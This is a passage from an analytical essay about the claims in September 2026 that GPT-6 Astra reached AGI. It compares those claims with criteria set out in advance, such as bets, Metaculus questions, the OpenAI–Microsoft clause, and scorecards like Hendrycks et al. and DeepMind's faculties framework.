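OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, at first to a limited set of organisations. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman told journalists he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He said people might look back in a few years and date AGI to "about this model", and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, quotes him as saying of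 AGI, "I think we're there."

Brockman did not name a threshold that Astra had crossed. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI's official launch posts listed benchmark results and did not use the term.

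In the earlier interview, Brockman had forecast AGI within a couple of years and said it would be uneven but able to do almost any intellectual task on a computer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* makes nearly the same promise: "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you." Brockman also told reporters that Astra's control of a user's computer was particularly important. He may well have applied his earlier criterion, in which case his criterion had not changed. But he did not say so, and neither he nor OpenAI said which tasks a sceptic should try or how many failures would refute the claim.

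OpenAI's own definitions don't settle the matter either. Meeting the one in its charter would require evidence that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Some of the launch benchmarks covered computer tasks from various professions, which is relevant evidence but not enough by itself. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had moved away from thresholds. In 2024 he said he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, since people would not agree on the month or even the year. By the time Astra appeared, he was calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

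Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the claim without Brockman's hedges. In a post on X, he praised Astra, mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train it, and wrote, "AGI has arrived" (Duprey, 2026, *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"*).

Huang had said something similar before. In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how soon an AI system could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. According to Fortune (2026), Huang answered, "I think we've achieved AGI," and added that Fridman had not said the company must keep its value. On an earnings call on 26 August, eleven days before the announcement, he said that AGI had already been achieved "for many tasks" and called such milestones "kind of senseless at this point".

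These statements are hard to reconcile, because if machines had achieved AGI by March, it did not arrive with Astra. Huang could have meant something more demanding by "AGI" in September than in March, but he gave no definition and no reason for a change. He also had a financial interest in the claim. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February, and that Huang was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre. He could still be right, but his interest gives readers more reason to want a stated test. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

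### Had the critics moved?

Most of the researchers who disputed the claims could do so without contradicting their earlier statements. Astra had nearly solved the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzle benchmark under one set of test conditions, but the foundation had written when it launched the benchmark that solving it would not prove AGI. The foundation repeated this in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, while calling the result a major milestone.

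Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He said he would "eat [his] hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Unlike Brockman and Huang, he offered a prediction that people can check. But matching every human ability is a much stricter standard than OpenAI's "most economically valuable work", so failing one task that a child can do would show that Astra falls short of Walsh's standard but would be little evidence that it falls short of OpenAI's.

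Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that "smarter than humans" doesn't specify which humans, at which tasks, or with which tools. She did not believe that Astra had achieved AGI, because there was no definition stable enough to judge it by. This is a strong objection to Brockman's announcement, but it supports withholding judgement, because without a stable definition nobody could show that Astra is not AGI either.

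Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first remark is an odd criticism of a system that is supposed to reach human level. If Astra could do everything an experienced AI researcher can, it would meet most definitions of AGI. The real objection is the lack of creativity, which needs its own test, preferably one that ordinary people can pass.

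Marcus responded on the day of the launch in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), where he called the model impressive but not proof of AGI and said he expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. He also felt vindicated because Astra seemed to build symbolic models of its surroundings (explicit descriptions of objects and rules), an approach he had advocated for nearly a decade. In December 2025 he had said that language models would probably never deliver the revolution their developers promised, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). These views are compatible if Astra works differently from earlier language models. But he admits that outsiders know little about how it works, so it is too early to say whether Astra supports or undermines his view.

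After Huang's post, Marcus complained that it contained "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* then accused Marcus of moving the goalposts himself. It said he had helped to write a definition of AGI but now pointed to ten tasks from a bet, several of which seemed to require superintelligence. The point about superintelligence is a fair criticism if most people could not do the tasks. But the accusation of moving the goalposts gets the order wrong. Marcus made the bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024, almost two years before Astra's release, and the definition came out in October 2025.

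## How have criteria for general AI written in advance fared?

Marcus's best defence against the charge of moving the goalposts was a list of tasks with a date on it. Others have written down what would count as general or human-level AI before any system met the description, sometimes with money at stake.

| Commitment | Written | What has to happen | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
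| Kapor–Kurzweil bet | 2002 | A computer passes a long Turing test | Three judges, chosen by a committee of three | End of 2029 |
| Question on "weakly general" AI | January 2020 | One system meets four conditions | The forecasting site Metaculus | None in practice (2200) |
| Question on general AI | August 2020 | One system meets four harder conditions | A demonstration, the developer's word or a vote of three people | None in practice (2199) |
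| Marcus's offer to Elon Musk | 2022 | AI does more than two of five tasks | Metaculus, for the version on its site | End of 2029 |
| Marcus–Brundage bet | December 2024 | AI does eight of ten tasks | Judges whom both men accept | End of 2027 |
| OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft | 2019, with later changes | OpenAI achieves AGI | OpenAI, and from October 2025 a panel of experts | Dropped in April 2026 |

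### A Turing test with rules

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The stake, $20,000 according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), goes to a charity the winner chooses. Turing had not specified how long the conversation should last or how skilled the judges should be. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) fills in many of the details.

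Three judges each exchange messages with one computer and three people, spending two hours on each, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. For the computer to pass, at least two judges must decide that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must also be at least as high as those of two of the three people.

This is a much harder test than the five-minute chats in which GPT-4.5 fooled most of its judges, so that result does not settle the bet. The ranking condition is also stricter than it looks. If the judges can't tell the computer from the people and rank the four candidates at random, the computer meets the condition only 9 times in 16, or about 56% of the time. The rules require at least three trials but do not specify how many the computer must pass. Over three trials, this computer would have about a 92% chance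 of meeting the ranking condition at least once, but only about an 18% chance of meeting it every time. The committee can decide how many passes are required, but it should do so before the first interview.

The two men were more careful about how the rules could change. Both must agree to any change, and they may make one only if the rules turn out to be inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or at odds with Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence. The last reason is broad enough that Kapor could argue for a change if a chatbot passed and still seemed stupid, but he would need Kurzweil's consent. If either man is no longer available, the decision goes to a committee with one member for each side and one neutral member.

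When a chatbot posing as a Ukrainian boy was said to have passed the Turing test in 2014, Kurzweil rejected the claim, even though it could have counted in his favor. He posted a transcript to show how poor the chatbot was, and he expected a long period of dubious claims. Rejecting this one was easier because his own rules would have made it hard to defend.

One definition has become harder to apply. It requires the judges and the human contestants to be people whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machine intelligence, even through an external computer. In 2002 this mostly excluded hypothetical people. Read literally in 2026, it might exclude anyone who works with a chatbot every day. The committee will have to specify the sensible reading, which is that nobody may consult a machine during the test.

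In September 2025, forecasters gave an 85% chance that a computer would pass this test in time, according to Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020). A smaller group on the same site forecast when an AI would pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, and its answers implied a chance below 75% by the same deadline. The two groups may have disagreed, but they may also have expected the bet's committee to pick less expert judges, which the rules allow.

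### Three conditions and an Atari game

In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) asked Metaculus users to forecast when a single AI system would meet four conditions, all supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person. In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026).

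| Condition | Met, on Mollick's count, by | Difficulty in judging it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | GPT-4.5 | The contest no longer runs |
| Do well on Winograd questions | GPT-3 | Some of the test's own designers no longer think a pass shows common sense |
| Beat 75% of students on the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages | GPT-4 | No more than nine SAT papers may be in the training data |
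| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | No system | Somebody has to try |

The Loebner Prize was a regular Turing test contest for chatbots. In 2020, referring to it must have seemed like a way to avoid writing new rules. After the contest ended, Metaculus's administrators had to work out from old transcripts what its judges would have done, and they noted that the judges had asked Winograd questions. Anthony could have avoided this problem by copying the contest's procedure into the question. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the Loebner condition was the hardest of the four, because it was the only one in which people try to catch the system out. If so, Mollick's count is generous, since GPT-4.5 faced untrained judges for only five minutes.

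The limit on SAT papers was a reasonable guard against memorised answers, but it is not much use in a public criterion because developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't check it. If a model was trained on much of the internet, its training data probably includes more than nine SAT papers.

Mollick also credits three different models, while the question requires one "unified" system, a condition Anthony added to exclude a bundle of specialised programs. Newer models can presumably do what GPT-3 and GPT-4 could, so the condition may be a formality, but somebody still has to test one system on all the criteria.

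By early 2026, the date of "weakly general" AI depended largely on a video game from the 1980s. In December 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was December 2026. By October 2025 it was October 2027, so after ten months of rapid progress the expected date was still two years away. A criterion that requires every condition is met only when the last one is, and the last may simply be one that nobody has a reason to attempt.

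### A robot in the definition

The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened seven months later. It requires a system that can reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields of expertise, solve programming problems and control a robot that assembles a model kit. Andy Matuschak, who quotes both definitions in his notes, thinks this one describes a weak superintelligence rather than AGI. He has a point about the combination, since many people could build the kit but few could also answer expert questions in dozens of fields.

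The question can close in three ways. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets all four conditions, its developer can state confidently and credibly that it does, or the question's author and two experts of his choice can decide by majority vote. The second route lets a company judge its own product, with only the word "credible" as a safeguard. Brockman's remarks in September 2026 still didn't qualify, because he said that AGI had arrived but not that Astra met the four conditions.

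As of early December 2026 the question was still open, and the median forecast from about 1,900 Metaculus users was April 2030. The median had been almost exactly the same in February 2025. It then moved to June 2033 by October 2025, and a page saved by the Longterm Wiki shows it at April 2033 in February 2026. The question's wording didn't change, so these swings reflect changes in what people expected or in who was forecasting.

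The robot condition is the one most likely to cause delay. In *Import AI 466*, Clark (2026) writes that most robots outside industry are still brittle and generalise poorly. But he also quotes Anthropic as saying that its models had improved at robotics through general scaling, without any concerted effort. If that continues, ordinary progress in language models might be enough to meet the condition.

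If it doesn't, the question could stay open for years after most people have stopped thinking of robots as part of AGI. This could happen without any change to the question's criteria, because other people's definitions have dropped physical work since 2020. Fixing a criterion in advance makes it easier to check whether the standard has changed, but it also makes the forecast a poor guide to when AI will meet the definitions that people now use.

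### From five tasks to ten

In 2022 Marcus offered Musk a bet on five tasks. An AI system would have to follow a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write a long program without bugs, and translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Most adults can do the first three but not the last two. The Long Now Foundation offered to host the bet, and Metaculus posted the tasks.

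A year and a half later, Shane Legg defined AGI as a system that does better than a typical person at virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. He added that some people now wanted a standard so high that most humans would fail it. Marcus replied that Legg himself had changed the standard, by lowering it. He wrote that in 2022 everyone had taken for granted that AGI meant more than beating ordinary people. He compared Legg's standard to buying a calculator that is merely better than the average human at arithmetic.

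Marcus's record supports him on his own position, since two of his five tasks were already beyond most people in 2022. It is weaker evidence about anyone else's. Metaculus and the Long Now Foundation host predictions that they don't endorse, and the lack of controversy at the time does not show that Legg agreed. The calculator example is a good argument for wanting reliable machines, but as a test of human-level intelligence it has the usual problem that people would fail it too, because they also make arithmetic mistakes.

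On 30 December 2024 Marcus agreed on a longer list with Brundage. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, say that four of the ten tasks are within reach of ordinary adults, two require expert ability and four are at the limit of what the most capable people can do:

- **Ordinary adults:** following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing accurate short biographies, and learning almost any new video game within hours.
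- **Experts:** writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert.
- **The most capable people:** writing Pulitzer-level books, writing Oscar-level screenplays, making Nobel-level discoveries, and formalising proofs from the mathematical literature.

Brundage wins the bet if AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. The bet leaves out physical tasks, partly so that the result would not depend on advances in hardware.

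Several details are better than in the earlier commitments. A task counts if it is feasible at a modest cost, for example a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if no company has done it. This would have solved the problem with the Atari game. Ten separate systems would not count, but some tailoring to each task is allowed because people also prepare before they write a screenplay. The two men also amended the terms in public. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, they limited it to papers that build on results already in computer-checked libraries, or that need only a little extra reading beyond them.

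That amendment made the task fairer but left it very strict, because the system must formalise all 20 papers. A system that succeeds on 95% of such papers would formalise all 20 only about 36% of the time, and it would need a success rate of almost 97% to have an even chance. The published terms still list the amount of extra reading as "TBA".

The word "bug-free" has also turned out to be a poor criterion. In July 2026 Clark's newsletter reported AI systems completing week-long programming tasks, well beyond what anyone could have shown when the men made the bet. But few professional programmers would promise that 10,000 lines of their code contained no bugs, and a judge who took the word literally could fail any program by finding one mistake.

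There is good evidence on learning new games. Astra solved almost all the unfamiliar interactive puzzles in ARC-AGI-3 when its harness preserved its reasoning between requests, compared with 62.7% in the standard harness. ARC Prize also found that Astra needed fewer actions than people on most levels. The bet allows tailoring, which suggests that the higher score should count. The judges would have to decide whether such puzzles are enough like "almost any new video game".

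Marcus had expected slower progress. *2025 in AI predictions* records his forecast that no single system would do more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. Requiring a single system is stricter than the terms of the bet, which rule out only using a completely different system for each task. He should not apply the stricter requirement in 2027.

Marcus was consistent when he pointed to this old list after Huang's announcement, but he and Brundage had agreed only that doing eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality, not that failing to do eight would be strong evidence against it. Hardly any human could do eight, so a system that falls short might still be as general as a person.

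### Eight out of ten

Requiring success at eight of the ten tasks, rather than all ten, can make the criterion much easier to meet. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of succeeding at each task, independently of the others. It would succeed at all ten about 35% of the time, but at least eight about 93% of the time.

| Chance on each task | All ten | At least eight |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 93% |
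| 80% | 11% | 68% |
| 70% | 3% | 38% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 5% |

So a system that is good at everything will usually fail if it must pass all ten, but will usually succeed if eight are enough. A mediocre system will seldom succeed under either rule, so allowing a couple of failures makes it less likely that a real ability is missed and adds little risk of crediting a mediocre system.

In practice the tasks are not independent, since a system that can follow a novel can probably follow a film. In the extreme case, where a system succeeds or fails at all ten together, it passes either threshold 90% of the time. The chance of doing all ten therefore ranges from 35% to 90%, depending on how correlated the tasks are, while the chance of doing at least eight hardly changes. This is another advantage of the lower threshold, because nobody knows how correlated the tasks will be for a new kind of system.

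The tasks in the bet also differ greatly in difficulty. A system that does all seven tasks other than the books, the screenplays and the Nobel-level discoveries still needs one of those three for Brundage to win. If it has a 20% chance at each, Brundage wins about 49% of the time. If it fails one of the seven, it needs two of the three, and his chance falls to about 10%. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from tasks on which the judges have to rely on taste. Two careful readers can disagree over whether a novel is good enough for a Pulitzer, and the prize goes to only a few books a year.

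In January 2025, forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. They also gave a 96% chance that AI would do more than two of his five earlier tasks before 2030. The extra two years and the lower threshold both help to explain the difference.

### What happens when money depends on the verdict?

Brundage put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. Taken at face value, those odds make sense only for someone at least 91% sure of winning. But both men have promised to donate their share whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the right to choose the charity, which probably matters less to them than their reputations.

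OpenAI and Microsoft had far more at stake. For years, their partnership included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the companies handled it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that do better than people at most economically valuable work. That is reasonable as a goal but too vague for a contract, because it doesn't specify how to count work, how much better the systems must be or who judges. OpenAI would gain if AGI was declared early and Microsoft would gain if it was declared late, so both had reason to exploit these ambiguities.

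In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a different test in 2023. Under that test, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but this test has poor construct validity. A program that only designed profitable drugs might pass, while a fully general system might fail if competitors sold similar ones cheaply. The test also still required judgement, because the systems only had to be capable of generating the profits, and lawyers could have disputed for years whether they were. The threshold makes more sense as a way to protect investors, who would keep their rights until the technology could repay them.

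In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This was an improvement, since OpenAI could no longer settle the question alone. But the panel could act only after a declaration, so OpenAI still controlled whether the question came up. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would also end by 2030 even without a verdict, which made the verdict less important. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed. They had never published the 2023 agreement, so outsiders could not check a claim of AGI against it.

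The trigger disappeared two months later. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* adds that the payments remain at 20% of revenue. Willison interpreted the announcement as ending the AGI clause, and Brockman confirmed this in September.

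This was probably sensible for the two companies, since dates and payment caps are much easier to enforce than a philosophical term. But everyone else lost an independent check on claims of AGI. Under the October 2025 terms, independent experts would have reviewed a formal declaration that Astra was AGI, and Microsoft would have had every reason to press for a thorough review. By September, Brockman could tell journalists that he thought AGI had arrived, and he didn't have to submit the claim to anyone. Siegler reads this as marketing and complains that OpenAI was flippant about a term it had itself made so loaded.

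Because money was at stake, the companies had to replace a vague phrase with a number and later appoint a judge. But the money also pushed the definition towards what a contract could measure, and eventually gave both companies a reason to stop asking whether the criterion had been met. A bet between people with equal stakes and no product to sell avoids giving them that reason, though few such bets are large enough to pay for serious testing.

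### Tests that nobody ran

A week after Brockman's announcement, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the previous 76 years, since neither Brockman nor Huang had named one. The society, which is linked to a conference and a journal on AGI, considered candidates including Turing's game, psychometric tests, the Marcus–Brundage list, driving, and the coffee test attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

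The society found results for Astra in reasoning, computer use, software engineering, science and professional work, but Astra had not been directly evaluated on other proposed dimensions. The comparison relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain from the way they built it.

Results from earlier models are a reasonable stopgap, since a newer model can usually do what an older one did. But developers also change things other than ability between models. A model trained to be frank about being an AI might do worse at Turing's game than its predecessor, even if it were more intelligent.

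The society also warned against adding up the achievements of different systems. Days after the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. The formalisation is directly relevant to the last task on the Marcus–Brundage list, but it covers only one proof, and the task requires 20 out of 20. The proof itself is evidence about OpenAI's research and the internal model, but it does not show that Astra could have found it.

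A test that nobody has run is neither a pass nor a failure, and how much it matters depends on the threshold. Suppose a system has done seven of ten tasks, nobody has tried it on the other three, and it has an independent, even chance of success on each. It then has an 87.5% chance of meeting a criterion that requires eight tasks but only a 12.5% chance of meeting one that requires all ten, so an enthusiast who ignores the untested tasks makes a much larger mistake under the stricter criterion.

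An even chance may be too generous. Companies choose many of the tests they report at a launch, and they have little reason to pick ones their model fails. This resembles the selective publication that made effects in animal studies look larger than they were. But results can also be missing for more innocent reasons. Some of the old proposals need a robot, and others are at most a paragraph long, so somebody would first have to write the rules.

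Some gaps would also be much easier to fill than others. Anyone with access to a leading model could try the Atari game, which allows at most 100 hours of play. A session of the Kapor–Kurzweil test needs at least 72 hours of interviews, and Kurzweil would have to find the money himself to hold one before 2029.

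## Can a scorecard or a series of benchmarks replace a single threshold?

Bets and contracts need a yes-or-no answer. If AI does seven of the ten tasks on the Marcus–Brundage list, Brundage loses just as he would if it did none, even though seven would be much better evidence of general ability. Some researchers have therefore tried to measure a system's progress instead. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, quoted in *Summits and Goalposts*, gives another reason to avoid a single verdict: the best systems now meet some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others'.

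### From emerging to superhuman

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and other researchers at Google DeepMind proposed *Levels of AGI*, a scheme that classifies systems by breadth (narrow or general) and by level of performance. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. Competent, expert and virtuoso systems match or beat 50%, 90% and 99% of skilled adults, and superhuman ones beat everybody. According to *AGI Defined*, a summary of the proposal, the team rated the large multimodal models of the time as "emerging AGI".

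Under this scheme, Huang's statement that AGI has arrived is incomplete until he names a level. But the labels can mislead too, since readers could easily take "emerging AGI", unlike "episodic-like memory", to mean the full ability.

Morris's team left open which tasks count and what share of them a system must master. The higher levels are also harder to reach than they seem, because "skilled adults" are people who already have the skill in question. A competent general system therefore has to do as well as the average lawyer at law, the average translator at translation, and so on through most cognitive work, which no person can do.

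### Ten domains, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is much more specific. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Marcus is one of its 33 authors, and Forrester accused him of abandoning this definition.

The tests come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities. Psychologists built it by giving people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each group points to a broad ability, such as reasoning or visual processing. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten domains on this basis and gave each one 10% of the total.

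| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

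The zeros for memory storage mean that neither model could reliably recall, for example, what a user had discussed with it the day before. Both also lost marks in memory retrieval for making things up. One sample question is how Napoleon won his South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought there.

In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores for only these two models, although developers had released several stronger ones. Anyone can score the newer models, because the scorecard is a list of tasks that people grade by hand. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the exact questions. But it also means that two graders can reach different totals, with no adjudicator to decide between them. The researchers usually treat success on an existing set of questions as necessary but not sufficient for "solving" a task, so a strict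 grader can always ask for more evidence.

### How should ten scores become one?

Adding up the ten domain scores is equivalent to taking their arithmetic mean, so a high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. A harmonic mean, which is ten divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, lowers the result even more when some scores are low.

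| Scores in the ten domains | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 1% | 90% | 63% | 9% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% |
| All ten at 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

With a pass mark of 80%, all four systems pass on the arithmetic mean, but only the last one passes on either of the others.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues against letting strengths in some areas offset gaps in others. He reasons that human abilities depend on one another and that a complex machine is often only as good as its weakest part. He gives GPT-5 an arithmetic mean of 58%, a geometric mean of 16% and a harmonic mean of 0%. (His domain scores add up to one point more than those in the table.) He then averages the results from a range of averaging rules between the harmonic and arithmetic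 means, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so the geometric mean of its scores should be zero. Fourati gets 16% because he replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, and his figure matches a value of one millionth of a full score. Using 1% instead would have given about 39%, and using a billionth would have given about 8%. No memory test can distinguish a millionth from a billionth, so this part of the score is arbitrary.

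The geometric mean is also very sensitive to scores near zero. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that is identical except that it scores 30% for memory storage. Its arithmetic mean would rise by three points, while its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. The improvement in memory might well be worth more than three points, but it is hard to believe it would more than triple the system's general intelligence.

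A deaf person would score zero on most of the auditory tasks. If they scored zero for the whole domain and had full marks everywhere else, their geometric mean would be zero, but nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence. So a rule under which a zero in any domain reduces the total to zero is too strict for people. Setting minimum scores only for abilities that most others depend on, such as reasoning and learning, would be more reasonable, though someone would have to choose these abilities and defend the choice.

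The choice of mean doesn't affect whether a system counts as AGI under the official rule, because Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term for a score of 100%, and any of these means is 100% only if all ten domain scores are. The choice does matter for the claim that GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI, and for anyone who would accept a lower pass mark. There is good reason to accept one, since the researchers concede that 100% represents mastery of everything tested, which is more than most educated people could manage. They also warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores.

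### Who chose the weights?

The researchers took their theory from human psychology rather than inventing it to reach a verdict on AI. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that whoever builds such a scorecard still chooses the weights, the conditions for the memory tests and the rule for combining scores.

Small choices can change the result noticeably. Memory takes up three of the ten domains. If it counted as one domain, scored as the average of the three, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to 65%.

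The choice of domains matters even more. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, and the scorecard leaves out six that concern the body or the senses. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives sensorimotor skill half of the total weight. A system with no body but perfect scores on every cognitive task would get 100% on the first scorecard and 50% on the second.

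Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and say they chose equal ones to emphasise breadth. They left out physical skills because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and motors.

### Which workarounds count as cheating?

A model with poor long-term memory can do well if its user supplies a huge amount of text with each request, and a model that misremembers facts can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call such substitutes "capability contortions" and argue that they create an illusion of generality. Supplying that much text each time is expensive, and they think it will fail on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience.

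A critic could reply that the researchers apply this rule unevenly. They tested GPT-5 in a mode that lets it write out its reasoning before answering, which also uses one strength, writing, to make up for a weakness in another area. People write things down for the same reason. It is also unclear why it should matter how a system remembers, if it remembers well enough.

Their best argument is the prediction that the workarounds will fail on long tasks, because it is testable. If a model with a large store of text handled a month-long project as well as a person, there would be little reason to deny it credit for memory. They do not object to added parts as such, and suggest that a separate module that keeps adjusting the model could provide real long-term memory.

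### Are people a good yardstick?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object to measuring generality against people at all. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with a computer. They think people seem general only because we cannot see our own blind spots. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

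This is a good argument against the word "general", but a much weaker one against the scorecard, because a machine can match a well-educated adult whether or not adults are specialists. Goldfeder's team would rather judge AI by how quickly it learns important tasks. Someone would still have to decide which tasks are important, so the disagreement over weights would continue.

A more serious problem is that the theory's list of abilities is based on differences between people. An ability that nearly everyone has hardly affects how people rank, so tests designed for people may leave it out. A machine could lack that ability and still get a high score.

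### A profile without a total

Google DeepMind published a second framework in March 2026. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, list ten faculties:

- Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking), and executive functions such as planning.
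- Two combine the others: problem solving and social cognition.

Speed makes up a tenth of the Hendrycks score, but the researchers leave it off the list and would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware.

They propose testing AI systems on hidden questions that an independent party has checked. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. Each system would get ten results, one for each faculty, showing the percentage of people it beats. These results would not be combined into a total, so nobody would have to choose how to average them.

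This improves on the earlier scorecards in several ways, particularly by testing people under the same conditions. But Burnell and colleagues suggest that a system below the human median on even one faculty has significant cognitive weaknesses. By that standard, most people have them too. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, one in 11 would be.

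They also write that a system above the median on all ten faculties would match the cognitive capabilities of at least half of the sample. This is true for each faculty separately. But under the same assumptions, a system just above the median on every faculty would outperform only about one person in 11 on all ten, because most people are above the median on at least one.

The researchers illustrated the framework with three hypothetical systems when they published it. They found large gaps in the available tests for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition, which include some of the abilities that people most often say AI lacks. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a contest to create the missing tests.

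### A benchmark that expects to be replaced

The ARC-AGI series is based on a different idea of intelligence. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by giving a system enough practice data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the tasks. By this definition, if two players reach the same standard at a new game, the one who needed less practice and less prior knowledge is more intelligent.

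Each version of the benchmark gives solvers unfamiliar puzzles that need very little knowledge.

| Version | What the solver has to do | Early AI result | Later AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
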